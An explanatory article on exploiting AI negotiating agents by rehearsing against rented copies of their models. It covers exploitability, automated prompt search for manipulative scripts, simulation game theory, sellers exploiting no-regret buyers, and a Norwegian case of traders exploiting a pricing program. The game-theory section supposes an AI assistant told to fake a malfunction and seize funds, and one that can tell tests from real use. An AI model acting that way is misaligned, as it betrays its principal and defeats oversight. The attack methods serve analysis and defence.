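# Rehearsing against a rented copy: how a widely shared AI negotiating model can be exploited

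## What it means to compute a strategy against a copy of someone's agent

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. It reads the other side's messages, makes and answers offers, and can close a deal within limits the principal sets. Many such agents consist of a large language model plus a page or so of instructions. Most principals rent the model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which sells access to the same model to anyone who pays, or download one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The other side can rent or download the same model, set up an approximate copy of the agent it is about to meet, and bargain with that copy a few hundred times. It can then use whichever approach made the most money in these trials in the real negotiation.

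In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where AI agents traded their owners' belongings, each participant was first interviewed about what to sell, at what price and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation starts) for that person's agent. The agents struck 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, and people then exchanged the real items. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic also sold access to that model, so a participant could have practised against it beforehand, though without another participant's system prompt.

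### The terms, in an invented sale

In an invented example, a seller has an item that cost $40, and a buyer has told an AI agent to pay no more than $80 for it. The buyer's agent is the *target agent*, the one the seller negotiates against, and the seller is the *counterparty*. If the seller practises on a copy of the model behind the buyer's agent, that copy is the *rented copy*.

A party's *limit price*, or reservation price, is the worst price it will accept. This buyer's limit is $80 and this seller's is $40. The prices between the two limits form the *bargaining range*, where both sides gain. If the buyer's limit were $35, there would be no bargaining range because no price would suit both.

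*Surplus* is what a party gains from a deal compared with no deal. The seller's surplus is the price minus its cost, and the buyer's is its limit minus the price. At $60 each side gains $20; at $70 the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10. The two gains add up to $40 at any price in the range, so the price only determines how the $40 is divided. If talks fail, neither side gets any of it.

An *anchor* is an opening number that pulls the final price towards itself. If the buyer's agent would settle at $60 after an opening of $70, but at $70 after an opening of $95, the higher opening has worked as an anchor. *Framing* is how an offer is worded or explained, as distinct from its terms. The seller can present $70 as "$25 off" or as "my usual rate", and a buyer who cares only about surplus should answer both the same way.

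A *concession pattern* is how far and how fast a party moves from its opening offer, and in response to what. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for one, used by a rule-based program selling freight transport in a simulated market. The program lowers its opening price by a first step, then makes each later step a fixed fraction of the one before, down to a floor at its worst acceptable deal. With an opening of $95, a first step of $10 and a fraction of 0.6, the offers run $95, $85, $79, $75.40, $73.24 and so on, approaching $70 without going below it. A buyer who knew the rule could work out the $70 after seeing three offers, then wait for the price to fall. People concede less evenly. In a simulated sale with the middle of the range at $230,000, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that human negotiators moved in bursts and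 then held firm, scoring 0.64 to 0.72 on an index of rigidity, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, as buyer, scored 0.008.

### Best response and exploitability

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round and picks rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a round.

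Finding a best response is much easier than solving a game, because the other player doesn't adapt during the search. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem, so standard trial-and-error learning applies. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) makes the same reduction for an attacker who can query the victim without limit and see its actions, but not its weights.

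A negotiator also has a reason to want a strategy made for one opponent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that no single policy is best against every opponent in their buyer–seller game. They then paired seven styles of prompt against one another, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fairness valuing", and none consistently did best.

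*Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against a strategy than against equilibrium play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play picks each move a third of the time, and any opponent averages zero against it, so the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 25 cents a round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses this definition for poker-like games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

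That definition is harder to apply to a sale. Both sides lose when talks fail, and many prices in the range can be equilibria, so a dollar figure for exploitability needs a stated benchmark. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* avoids this problem by testing models in auctions, markets and public-goods games whose equilibria can be calculated exactly. In the invented sale, the benchmark could be guaranteed agreement at $60, which gives the seller $20. If a script then earns the seller $22.50 on average against the buyer's agent, that agent's exploitability is at least $2.50.

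A search gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, because it may miss the best counter-strategy. Timbers and colleagues tested their search program in a poker variant against a player that always calls. Even against this very simple opponent, the program won 69% of what a perfect best response would have won. They also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable by this measure as a program that always resigns, though its weakness takes far more effort to find.

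A strategy specialised against one opponent can fail if that opponent changes or the model of them rests on incomplete evidence. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) gives an extreme case from rock-paper-scissors. An adversary trained against a player who always picks rock learns to play paper every time, and never wins again once that player switches to scissors. In a small poker game, Li and Huang had a program respond fully to a model of its opponent built from incomplete evidence, and its losses reached 0.66 chips a hand against one opponent. A half-strength response gained far more relative to its risk. Against one opponent that deviated strongly, it captured 46% of the available gain while being 6% as exploitable as the full response.

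### The procedure

The rehearsing party starts by copying the situation: the same model and version, the instructions as far as it knows them, the item, the turn limit, and who speaks first. Leaving something out can weaken the resulting strategy. In the freight tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues had trained one policy only on isolated negotiations, without rival sellers. Its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when customers became scarce and it had to compete for them.

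The rehearsing party next prepares candidate scripts. Each script is a plan for one side of the talks, with an opening price, a concession pattern, a framing and a point at which to walk away. Language models usually vary their replies from run to run, so the party runs each script many times and averages the profit, counting a failed deal as zero. It then either keeps the best script or keeps several, writes variations on them and repeats the round. At the end, it retests the winner on runs that weren't used to choose it.

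*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop. The search starts from a set of prompts for the attacking side. In each of five rounds, it produces three variants of each prompt, plays every variant against a fixed target agent, and keeps the four with the highest average surplus. Afterwards, the original attacker and the winning one each play 20 new episodes. One of the paper's four games is a trade between a buyer who values the good at 80 and a seller with a cost of 40, with at most ten turns. The search receives only one number per episode, the attacker's surplus, so it can keep a prompt without anyone explaining why it works or deciding whether it counts as honest persuasion or manipulation.

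### Three levels of access

The most favourable case for the counterparty is a copy that runs the same model with the same instructions as the principal's agent. This can happen when a company sells a finished negotiating agent and the counterparty opens its own account. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses the term "gray-box access" for an attacker who can run a copy of the victim without direct access to its weights, and notes that any commercially available or open-source system allows this. Even then, the copy lacks the principal's private facts. A seller who does not know that the buyer's limit is $80 has to rehearse against a range of possible limits, and a script that holds out for $70 makes no sale to a buyer whose limit is $65.

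A counterparty may have the same model but not know its instructions, as in the all-Opus markets in Project Deal. It can write a range of plausible instructions, rehearse against each, and prefer scripts that do well across all of them. *Imitating Opponent to Win* gives some theoretical support for this. If the practice opponents choose actions much as the true one does, the counterparty's worst-case loss stays small, growing with the square root of the distance between them. The bound gives no useful guarantee when the practice opponents are arbitrary, so it is worth measuring how much a new system prompt changes a model's bargaining.

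The counterparty may have access only to the live agent, because it does not know which model the agent uses or cannot rent that model. It can practise on some other model and hope that the tactic carries over, which the Go paper treats as an extreme form of attack, or it can learn from real deals. In a method built by Liu and colleagues, a second model studies the record of past negotiations and imitates the opponent, so that the agent can test candidate replies on it before sending one. This is also rehearsal, but the imitation is based on however many deals the parties have already done. Seeing past deals is not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues let two Gemini-2.5-Flash models negotiate 20 times with the full record in view, performance mostly stayed at its starting level.

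### Why practice offline is different

A seller who misjudges a $95 opening with a live customer loses a sale. If the seller makes the same mistake against the rented copy, they lose a usage fee, or some computing time if they run downloaded weights. Whether rehearsing is profitable overall depends on its cost, the gain per deal and the number of deals.

Practicing on a copy leaves no trace with the buyer, so the first version of the tactic the buyer sees may be the finished one. In repeated live dealing, failed attempts accumulate in the buyer's records, where a person or the agent itself may notice a pattern and change course.

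A copy also lets someone replay the same situation with different strategies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, ran agents on GLEE, an online platform for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The platform cannot replay the same opponent in the same state under two policies, so they built an offline simulation to make that comparison. Their live results show how slowly evidence accumulates without replay. Over 334 games of each type, one policy scored 1.9 to 5.9 percentile points higher than the other, but the 95% confidence intervals for these differences all included zero.

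Replaying a negotiation can show the effect of a single sentence. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) has agents negotiate with a counterparty that follows fixed rules, and runs an episode with and without a sentence that gives away private information, such as a deadline. If the agent also follows fixed rules, the difference between the two results is exactly how much the sentence hurt the agent's outcome. A language model's replies vary, so for a language model the difference is an estimate that improves with more pairs of runs. A counterparty with a rented copy can measure the effect of an anchor or a phrase in the same way.

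### Two scripts compared

In the invented sale, the seller rehearses two scripts against a copy of the buyer's agent. In one, the seller asks a firm $60, and the agent accepts 80% of the time. In the other, the seller opens at $95 and comes down to $70, and the agent accepts 75% of the time.

| Script | Price if agreed | Deals closed | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
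| Firm $60 | $60 | 80% | $16.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| Open at $95, settle at $70 | $70 | 75% | $22.50 | $7.50 | $30.00 |

The seller's $22.50 is 75% of a $30 gain, and the other entries are calculated the same way. By switching to the anchored script, the seller gains $6.50 per negotiation and the buyer loses $8.50. The $2 difference arises because five more negotiations in a hundred end without a deal, and each deal would have been worth $40 to the two sides together.

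The seller does not know these true averages and has to estimate them from practice runs. Each run yields either a fixed gain *g*, with probability *p*, or nothing, so the standard deviation of a single run is *g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is $8.00 for the firm script and about $13.00 for the anchored one. The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. After 100 runs per script, the standard errors are $0.80 and $1.30, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.80² + 1.30²), or about $1.53. The true gap of $6.50 is more than four times that, and chance would reverse the order in only about one in 100,000 such comparisons. With 20 runs per script, the order would be wrong about 3% of the time. Smaller gaps take far more runs to detect. If two scripts each had the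 anchored script's standard deviation and their averages differed by $1, the seller would need around 1,350 runs of each for that gap to equal two standard errors.

### The best of many scripts

A seller who tries 50 scripts and reports the highest average will overstate its profit, even if every average is an unbiased estimate, because the script with the highest average tends to have been lucky as well as good. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate. In the standard illustration, three options have equal true value, and each is estimated with an error of one standard deviation. The chosen option's estimate is then 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. The table in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and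 Winkler, 2007) shows that this overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation and 0.07 when they differ by three.

Suppose the seller has 50 variations on the anchored script, all truly worth $22.50, and runs each 100 times. The best of the 50 will average about $25.40. The extra $2.90 is luck, and 100 fresh runs of the winner should average around $22.50. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines the same bias in randomized experiments and warns that statistical corrections that remove it can make the estimate noisier. For a seller with a rented copy, the simplest remedy is to do new runs, which are cheap.

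Fresh runs on the copy cannot correct for differences between it and the deployed agent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate overall and the analyst keeps separate data for testing, yet the option that looks best is worth zero, despite a predicted value comparable to the true optimum. The optimisation had selected an option in the region where the model was wrong. A search over scripts can likewise select one that works only because of quirks in the rented copy. If the buyer's instructions tell the agent to disregard any opening above $80, and the seller's copy lacks that line, the anchored script will keep averaging $22.50 however many times the seller retests it on the copy, and the seller will learn its real value only in the live deal.

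## What game theory says about a player who can be simulated

A seller who rehearses against a rented copy treats the buyer's agent as fixed, but a buyer who expects this can choose a different agent. Game theory covers both whether to find out the other side's strategy and which strategy to adopt when the other side may find it out.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) define a *simulation game*, an ordinary two-player game in which one player can also pay a fixed cost to learn the other's move in advance and choose the best response. The other player can't tell whether they have been simulated.

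### The trust game

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. Bobble may instead have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox first. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

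| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would earn more by defecting on anyone who trusted it. Adding the sandbox doesn't make constant simulation an equilibrium. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, so Alice would save the fee by trusting it without simulating, and Bobble would go back to defecting. In the equilibrium where simulation helps, each player randomizes between moves, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

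Let *q* be the probability that Bobble defects, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. If Alice trusts blindly, she earns 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, which is 25 − 125*q*. If she simulates, she trusts Bobble only when it is going to cooperate, and averages 25(1 − *q*) − 7, or 18 − 25*q*. These averages are equal when 100*q* = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. It is indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, instead of nothing for both. The equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without simulating still exists, so simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it.

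With a general cost *c*, in thousands, the same algebra gives a defection rate of *c*/100, for costs up to 20. Alice's 5/6 doesn't change, because the fee isn't part of Bobble's payoffs and so doesn't affect what makes Bobble indifferent. Cheaper simulation therefore reduces defection without increasing simulation. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of breakpoints, the simulator's strategy is constant and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

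They define the *value of information of simulation* as the simulator's average payoff when it knows each move before answering, minus the best average it could get without knowing. If the other player makes move *b* with probability *q*(*b*), and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the simulator's payoff from answering with *a*, this value is

Σ *q*(*b*) max *u*(*a*, *b*) − max Σ *q*(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where each sum runs over the other player's moves and each maximum over the simulator's. Against the assistant that defects 7% of the time, Alice would average 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 with free advance knowledge and 16.25 without it. The difference is 7, exactly the fee. The two must match whenever a simulator in equilibrium sometimes looks and sometimes doesn't, since otherwise it would always do one or the other.

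All of this works only if the assistant in the sandbox is the one Alice later deals with, and if it can't tell a test from a real interaction. Bobble could hand over false code or change the code afterwards. A seller's rented copy usually lacks the buyer's instructions, which is a milder version of the same problem.

### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They proved that, except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it takes few enough resources. Simulation has quite different effects in other games.

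In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose the simulator tries to guess a number the other player picks from 1 to 10, winning a dollar if it's right and losing one if it's wrong. It loses 80 cents a round on average without simulation, but wins a dollar every round if it can simulate for free. Dividing the $40 in the invented sale is also zero-sum once a deal is certain. But talks can fail, so the sale as a whole isn't zero-sum, and simulation could hurt the simulator.

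It does so in what the paper calls the commitment game. The simulator picks the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulated player does better with Left whatever the simulator picks. The simulator therefore picks Down, which gives it 2 and the simulated player 1. But if the simulator is certain to run the simulation before choosing, the simulated player can pick Right. The simulator's best response is then Up, which gives it 1 and the simulated player 2. Making simulation free and optional is enough to create this second equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator, alongside the first. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, the first equilibrium disappears.

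Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two founders can build a business worth 100 to each. One of them then locks her share behind a four-letter password. Her partner doesn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would land him in jail. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would take the money. She would expect that and refuse to go into business with him.

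### What randomising hides

The founder's problem arises because, in the game-theoretic model, simulation predicts the exact move, including the outcome of any coin the simulated player tosses. Rehearsal against a language model is usually less informative. A seller can learn that an agent accepts $70 about 75% of the time and still not know how it will answer the next offer.

The follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), covers this case. It distinguishes *pure-strategy simulation*, which gives the exact move, from *mixed-strategy simulation*, which gives only the probabilities. Against a rock-paper-scissors program that picks each move with probability one third, a player with pure-strategy simulation wins every round, while one with mixed-strategy simulation learns nothing useful. The founder is also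 safe again under mixed-strategy simulation if she draws her password at random, because her partner learns only that every password is equally likely.

Randomising matters even more over many rounds. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) proves that every deterministic learning rule fails against a hostile enough opponent. The opponent predicts the rule's action in each round, then gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The rule earns nothing, while playing some single action in every round would have earned at least half the maximum.

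But the same unpredictability can destroy the benefits of simulation. In the follow-up's trust game, Alice and her counterpart Bob each earn 20 if he cooperates. If he defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation costs her 2. Bob's robot can now cooperate with some probability *p*, and Alice gains from trusting it if 20*p* exceeds 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 83.3%. She has already paid the fee when she sees the robot's probabilities, so she will trust any robot above that threshold, and Bob has no reason to send one that cooperates more often. At 83.3%, Alice gains nothing on average from trusting the robot and can't recover the fee, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks out.

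Cooperation returns if Alice has a safer way of trusting, in which she and Bob each earn 10 if his robot cooperates and she loses 25 if it defects. To keep her from choosing this option over full trust, the robot must cooperate at least 88% of the time. Full trust is then worth about 6 to her, enough to cover a low simulation fee. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends that robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes takes the safer option without simulating.

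A negotiator can therefore randomise to keep a single move secret, but this does little to protect its average behaviour. In the invented sale, the anchored script exploited the agent's acceptance rate at $70, which the seller could measure on a rented copy even though individual answers varied. Rehearsal amounts to simulation by repeated sampling, which Kovařík and colleagues leave for future work.

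### Splitting 100

Two players have 100 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept anything offers 1, or even 0. A proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything below 50 offers 50, because keeping 50 is better than getting nothing.

A responder who accepts any offer and one who holds out for half are both perfectly predictable, so a proposer with a copy of either could forecast every answer. Measured against an even split, exploitability is 49 or 50 for the responder who accepts anything and zero for the one who holds out for half. Whether predictability hurts or helps a player depends on how well that player does when the other side responds optimally to their known strategy.

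The stubborn responder should welcome rehearsal. A proposer who hasn't rehearsed may offer 30, which the responder rejects, leaving both with nothing, while one who has rehearsed offers 50. The same logic applies in the commitment game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a player who is paid to simulate the other always does, and the simulated player then in effect moves first. Economists call such a player a *Stackelberg leader*, someone who publicly commits to a strategy and lets the other side adapt to it.

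The same argument applies to demands above 50. A responder known to refuse anything below 90 would get 90 from a proposer who cares only about this one deal, since 10 is still better than nothing. The simulation game assumes a proposer like this, who always takes the best available answer and never makes a threat. Real sellers may have other customers, or may turn down bad terms so that buyers stop sending agents that insist on them. Sellers can also commit to demands of their own, and if each side is known to insist on 60, there is no deal.

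A commitment also has to hold under pressure. If an agent is told to refuse anything below 50 but accepts 30 after hearing the right story, a counterparty who has found that story in rehearsal can get it to accept 30. Firmness also loses deals when the other side can't meet the agent's terms. If a buyer would pay up to $80 but its agent never goes above $60, it can't make a deal with a seller whose cost is $65, even though the two had $15 to share.

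Randomising can reduce that loss. Suppose the responder always accepts 50 or more, and accepts a lower offer *x* with a probability just under 50/(100 − *x*). For an offer of 20, the probability must be below 62.5%. If it is 60%, a proposer who offers 20 averages 0.6 × 80 = 48, less than the 50 it would keep by offering half. A proposer who has measured these rates on a copy therefore still offers 50, while one who hasn't tested a copy and offers 20 still gets a deal 60% of the time.

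The analysis changes again when both sides can simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that two agents can sustain cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they watch simulations of their own encounter and can't tell whether they are inside one. However, the same arrangement allows one agent to extort the other.

### What a hidden limit price protects

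In the split of 100, both players know how much they are dividing. In most sales the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit price, and this protects the buyer even if its behaviour is otherwise fully predictable.

Suppose the seller's cost is $40 and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100. At a fixed price *p* in that range, the seller makes a sale with probability (100 − *p*)/60 and earns *p* − 40 per sale, so its average profit is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*)/60. Average profit is highest at $70, where half of all buyers accept and the seller averages $15. If the seller knew each buyer's limit, it could charge that amount and average $30.

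| What the seller knows | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus | Lost to failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | $15.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Whether the limit is above or below $70 | $18.75 | $9.38 | $1.88 |
| The exact limit | $30.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

So secrecy is worth $7.50 a deal to the average buyer, but it costs the buyer and seller together $7.50 in sales that should have happened.

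The middle row shows that a partial leak needn't hurt buyers. A seller who knows only whether a buyer's limit is in the upper or lower half of the range charges the upper half $70, as before, and the lower half $55, which many of them can now afford. This works only if buyers with high limits can't get the lower price by passing for buyers with low ones, which all of them would like to do.

A rented copy doesn't contain the principal's limit, but the seller can use it to learn how the limit affects the agent's behaviour. The seller can give the copy a limit of $60, then $70, then $80, and record the opening bids. If the agent always opens at 60% of its limit, the seller can infer from a live opening bid of $48 that the limit is $80. Predictability harms the principal here because the opening bid depends on a limit the principal wants to keep secret. An agent that opened at the same number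 whatever its limit would be just as predictable, but the seller couldn't infer the limit from its opening bid.

### Selling to a buyer with a known learning rule

A seller who deals repeatedly with the same automated buyer may not need to know the buyer's limit. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) considered a buyer that adjusts its bids by a standard learning rule. They found that knowing the type of rule was enough for the seller to collect nearly all that the goods were worth to the buyer.

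These rules are designed to keep *regret* low. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing, in every round, the single action that turned out best overall. A *no-regret* rule is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does. A common example is multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the power of the action's total past payoff, where ε sets the speed of learning and each round's payoff is between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, an action whose total payoff is 3 higher than another's is eight times as likely to be chosen. Braverman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that most advertisers bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning.

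Multiplicative weights and several other popular rules are also *mean-based*, meaning they hardly ever choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best one's. The seller exploits this seemingly sensible behavior.

The paper works through an example, rescaled here to dollars and 1,200 rounds. The item costs the seller nothing. In each round the buyer's limit is $25 with probability one half, $50 with probability one quarter and $100 with probability one quarter, and the buyer's rule tallies past payoffs separately for each limit. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of $25 a round, or $30,000 in total. Instead, the seller allows only two bids, $0 or $100. If the buyer bids $0, it doesn't get the item. If it bids $100, it gets the item free in the first 600 rounds and pays the full $100 in the last 600.

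In the free rounds, bidding $100 builds up a record of large gains at every limit. When the price jumps, the buyer keeps bidding $100 until its losses cancel those gains. At a limit of $25, the bid gained $25 a round and now loses $75, so the buyer stops after round 800. At a limit of $50, the bid gained $50 a round and now loses $50, so the gains run out only at the end.

| Buyer's limit | Rounds in which it buys | Average surplus per round |
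|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1–800 | $0 |
| $50 | 1–1,200 | $0 |
| $100 | 1–1,200 | $50 |

The seller collects $20,000 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always pays, and another $20,000 in the last 400 rounds, when it pays half the time. The $40,000 total is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. With enough rounds, the seller can get as close as it likes to the full $60,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. It does this by adding more bid levels and timing the cheap and expensive periods of each so that the buyer's tally runs out only at the end. The seller can fix the whole schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works for every distribution of limits. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to an auction with several mean-based buyers, again without the seller knowing their exact rules.

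Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer could keep paying $100 for something worth $50, because it cannot tell whether the expensive rounds are a new norm or an anomaly. They say we can see the mistake only because we know the schedule. The buyer has also met the standard its designers set, since at a limit of $50 it ends with a surplus of zero, and neither of its two bids would have done better if played throughout.

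The scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid above its limit. A buyer that never does so is partly protected, but a seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by starting high and then lowering the price. In the same example, the seller accepts bids of $50 in every round but accepts bids of $25 only after a third of the rounds have passed. A buyer with a limit of $100 keeps paying $50 to the end, because the total past payoff from bidding $25 never quite overtakes the total from bidding $50. The seller makes $35,000.

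These results apply to software that updates a tally over a long series of deals. A language-model agent that starts every negotiation afresh from the same instructions has no tally for a seller to build up and then run down. An agent that carries notes from deal to deal and favours whatever has worked best on average might be exploitable in the same way, but the proofs don't establish that such an agent is mean-based.

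### Learning rules that hold the seller to a fixed price

The mean-based buyer's mistake was to compare its results only with what fixed bids would have earned. When its limit was $50, it would have done better to act as it did when its limit was $25 and stop after round 800. Braverman and colleagues built a no-regret rule that also checks, at each limit, whether the buyer would have earned more by playing as if its limit were lower. A seller facing a buyer that uses this rule can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price every round. Their proof relies on the similarity between a buyer that has no regret about not playing as if its limit were lower and a buyer that has no reason to lie about its limit.

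Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the question to general two-player games without private information. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which is what a player earns by committing to a strategy first when the other side then responds as well as it can. Under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can get arbitrarily close to this value. Against some mean-based learners, the player can get more, though never in a constant-sum game or when the learner has only two actions. Having only two actions doesn't protect the learner when limits are private, since the buyer in the 1,200 rounds had only two bids and still overpaid.

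The protection that works in every such game is *no swap regret*. A learner has no swap regret if, for each of its actions, it wouldn't have gained by switching to some other action in every round where it played that one. Hartline explains why this protects against the lure. A mean-based learner judges every action on one long record, so old gains can hide new losses for a long time. A learner that tracks swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it has played, so it starts collecting fresh evidence as soon as it switches to a new action. In Hartline's example, an opponent that makes one move for half the game and another for the rest earns about 1 per round against a mean-based learner, while commitment would earn it 0. A learner with no swap regret would find the better reply soon after its first switch.

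*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule that leaves substantial swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can earn well above its Stackelberg value. When the learner has private information, such as a limit price, even a rule with no swap regret may not hold the opponent to that value, and stronger conditions are needed.

For auctions, researchers have since found simpler safeguards. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) covers auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. It proves that a buyer can keep the seller from earning more than the best one-shot revenue by using gradient ascent, which adjusts bids in small steps in whichever direction would have raised the buyer's payoff. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao,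 2026) shows that any no-regret rule can give this protection if the buyer changes what it learns. Instead of learning a separate bid for each limit, the buyer orders its possible limits from lowest to highest and learns the cut-off points at which its bid should step up. The rule must receive feedback on how moving those cut-offs would have changed the buyer's payoff. Even multiplicative weights is then safe, although it let the seller collect nearly everything when the buyer kept a separate tally for each limit.

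## Two Norwegian traders and a broker's pricing program

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money from a trading program by working out how it changed its prices after each trade. It belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of Interactive Brokers, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. The two men didn't know each other and found the weakness separately. A district court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but they won on appeal, and Norway's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2012.

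### How the trades worked

Timber Hill was a *market maker*, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell the same share throughout the day. It earns the *spread*, the gap between the price it buys at (the bid) and the higher price it sells at (the ask). *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), concerns the firm's quotes for three thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The traders noticed that the firm's pricing program automatically moved both prices after a trade, no matter how few shares were traded.

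They began by buying a fairly large block of shares at the program's asking price, and the program raised both its bid and its asking price. They then made several small purchases at the asking price, and the program raised its quotes after each one. Once the bid was high enough, they sold everything back to the program. It lowered its quotes as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first. They also did the reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back cheaply.

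In an invented example, the program starts with a bid of 99 kroner and an ask of 101. It raises both by 1 krone after any purchase and lowers both by 1 krone after any sale, whatever the size.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 101 and 103 |
| Buys 10 | 103 | 102 and 104 |
| Buys 10 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
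| Buys 10 | 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Sells 1,000 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Sells 40 | 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner and gets back 108,120, a profit of 2,980 before fees. He makes 3 kroner a share on the block, or 3,000 kroner, and loses 20 kroner on the 40 extra shares, because they cost 103.50 on average and sell for 103.

In general, if the spread is *s* and each purchase moves the quotes by *d*, a trader who makes *k* purchases gains *kd* − *s* on each share in the block. Here that is 5 × 1 − 2 = 3. The first two purchases only make up for the spread. Each later purchase, of only ten shares, adds 1,000 kroner to the value of the block.

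The flaw was that a trade of ten shares moved the price as much as a trade of a thousand. Suppose the program had moved its quotes in proportion to trade size, by 1 krone per 1,000 shares. The four small purchases would have raised the bid by only 0.04 kroner, to 100.04, and the trader would have lost 0.96 kroner on every share in the block.

The real scheme also needed a quiet market. The traders usually had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else moved the price. In the example, another owner of the shares could sell to the program at 104 before the traders did and push the bid back down.

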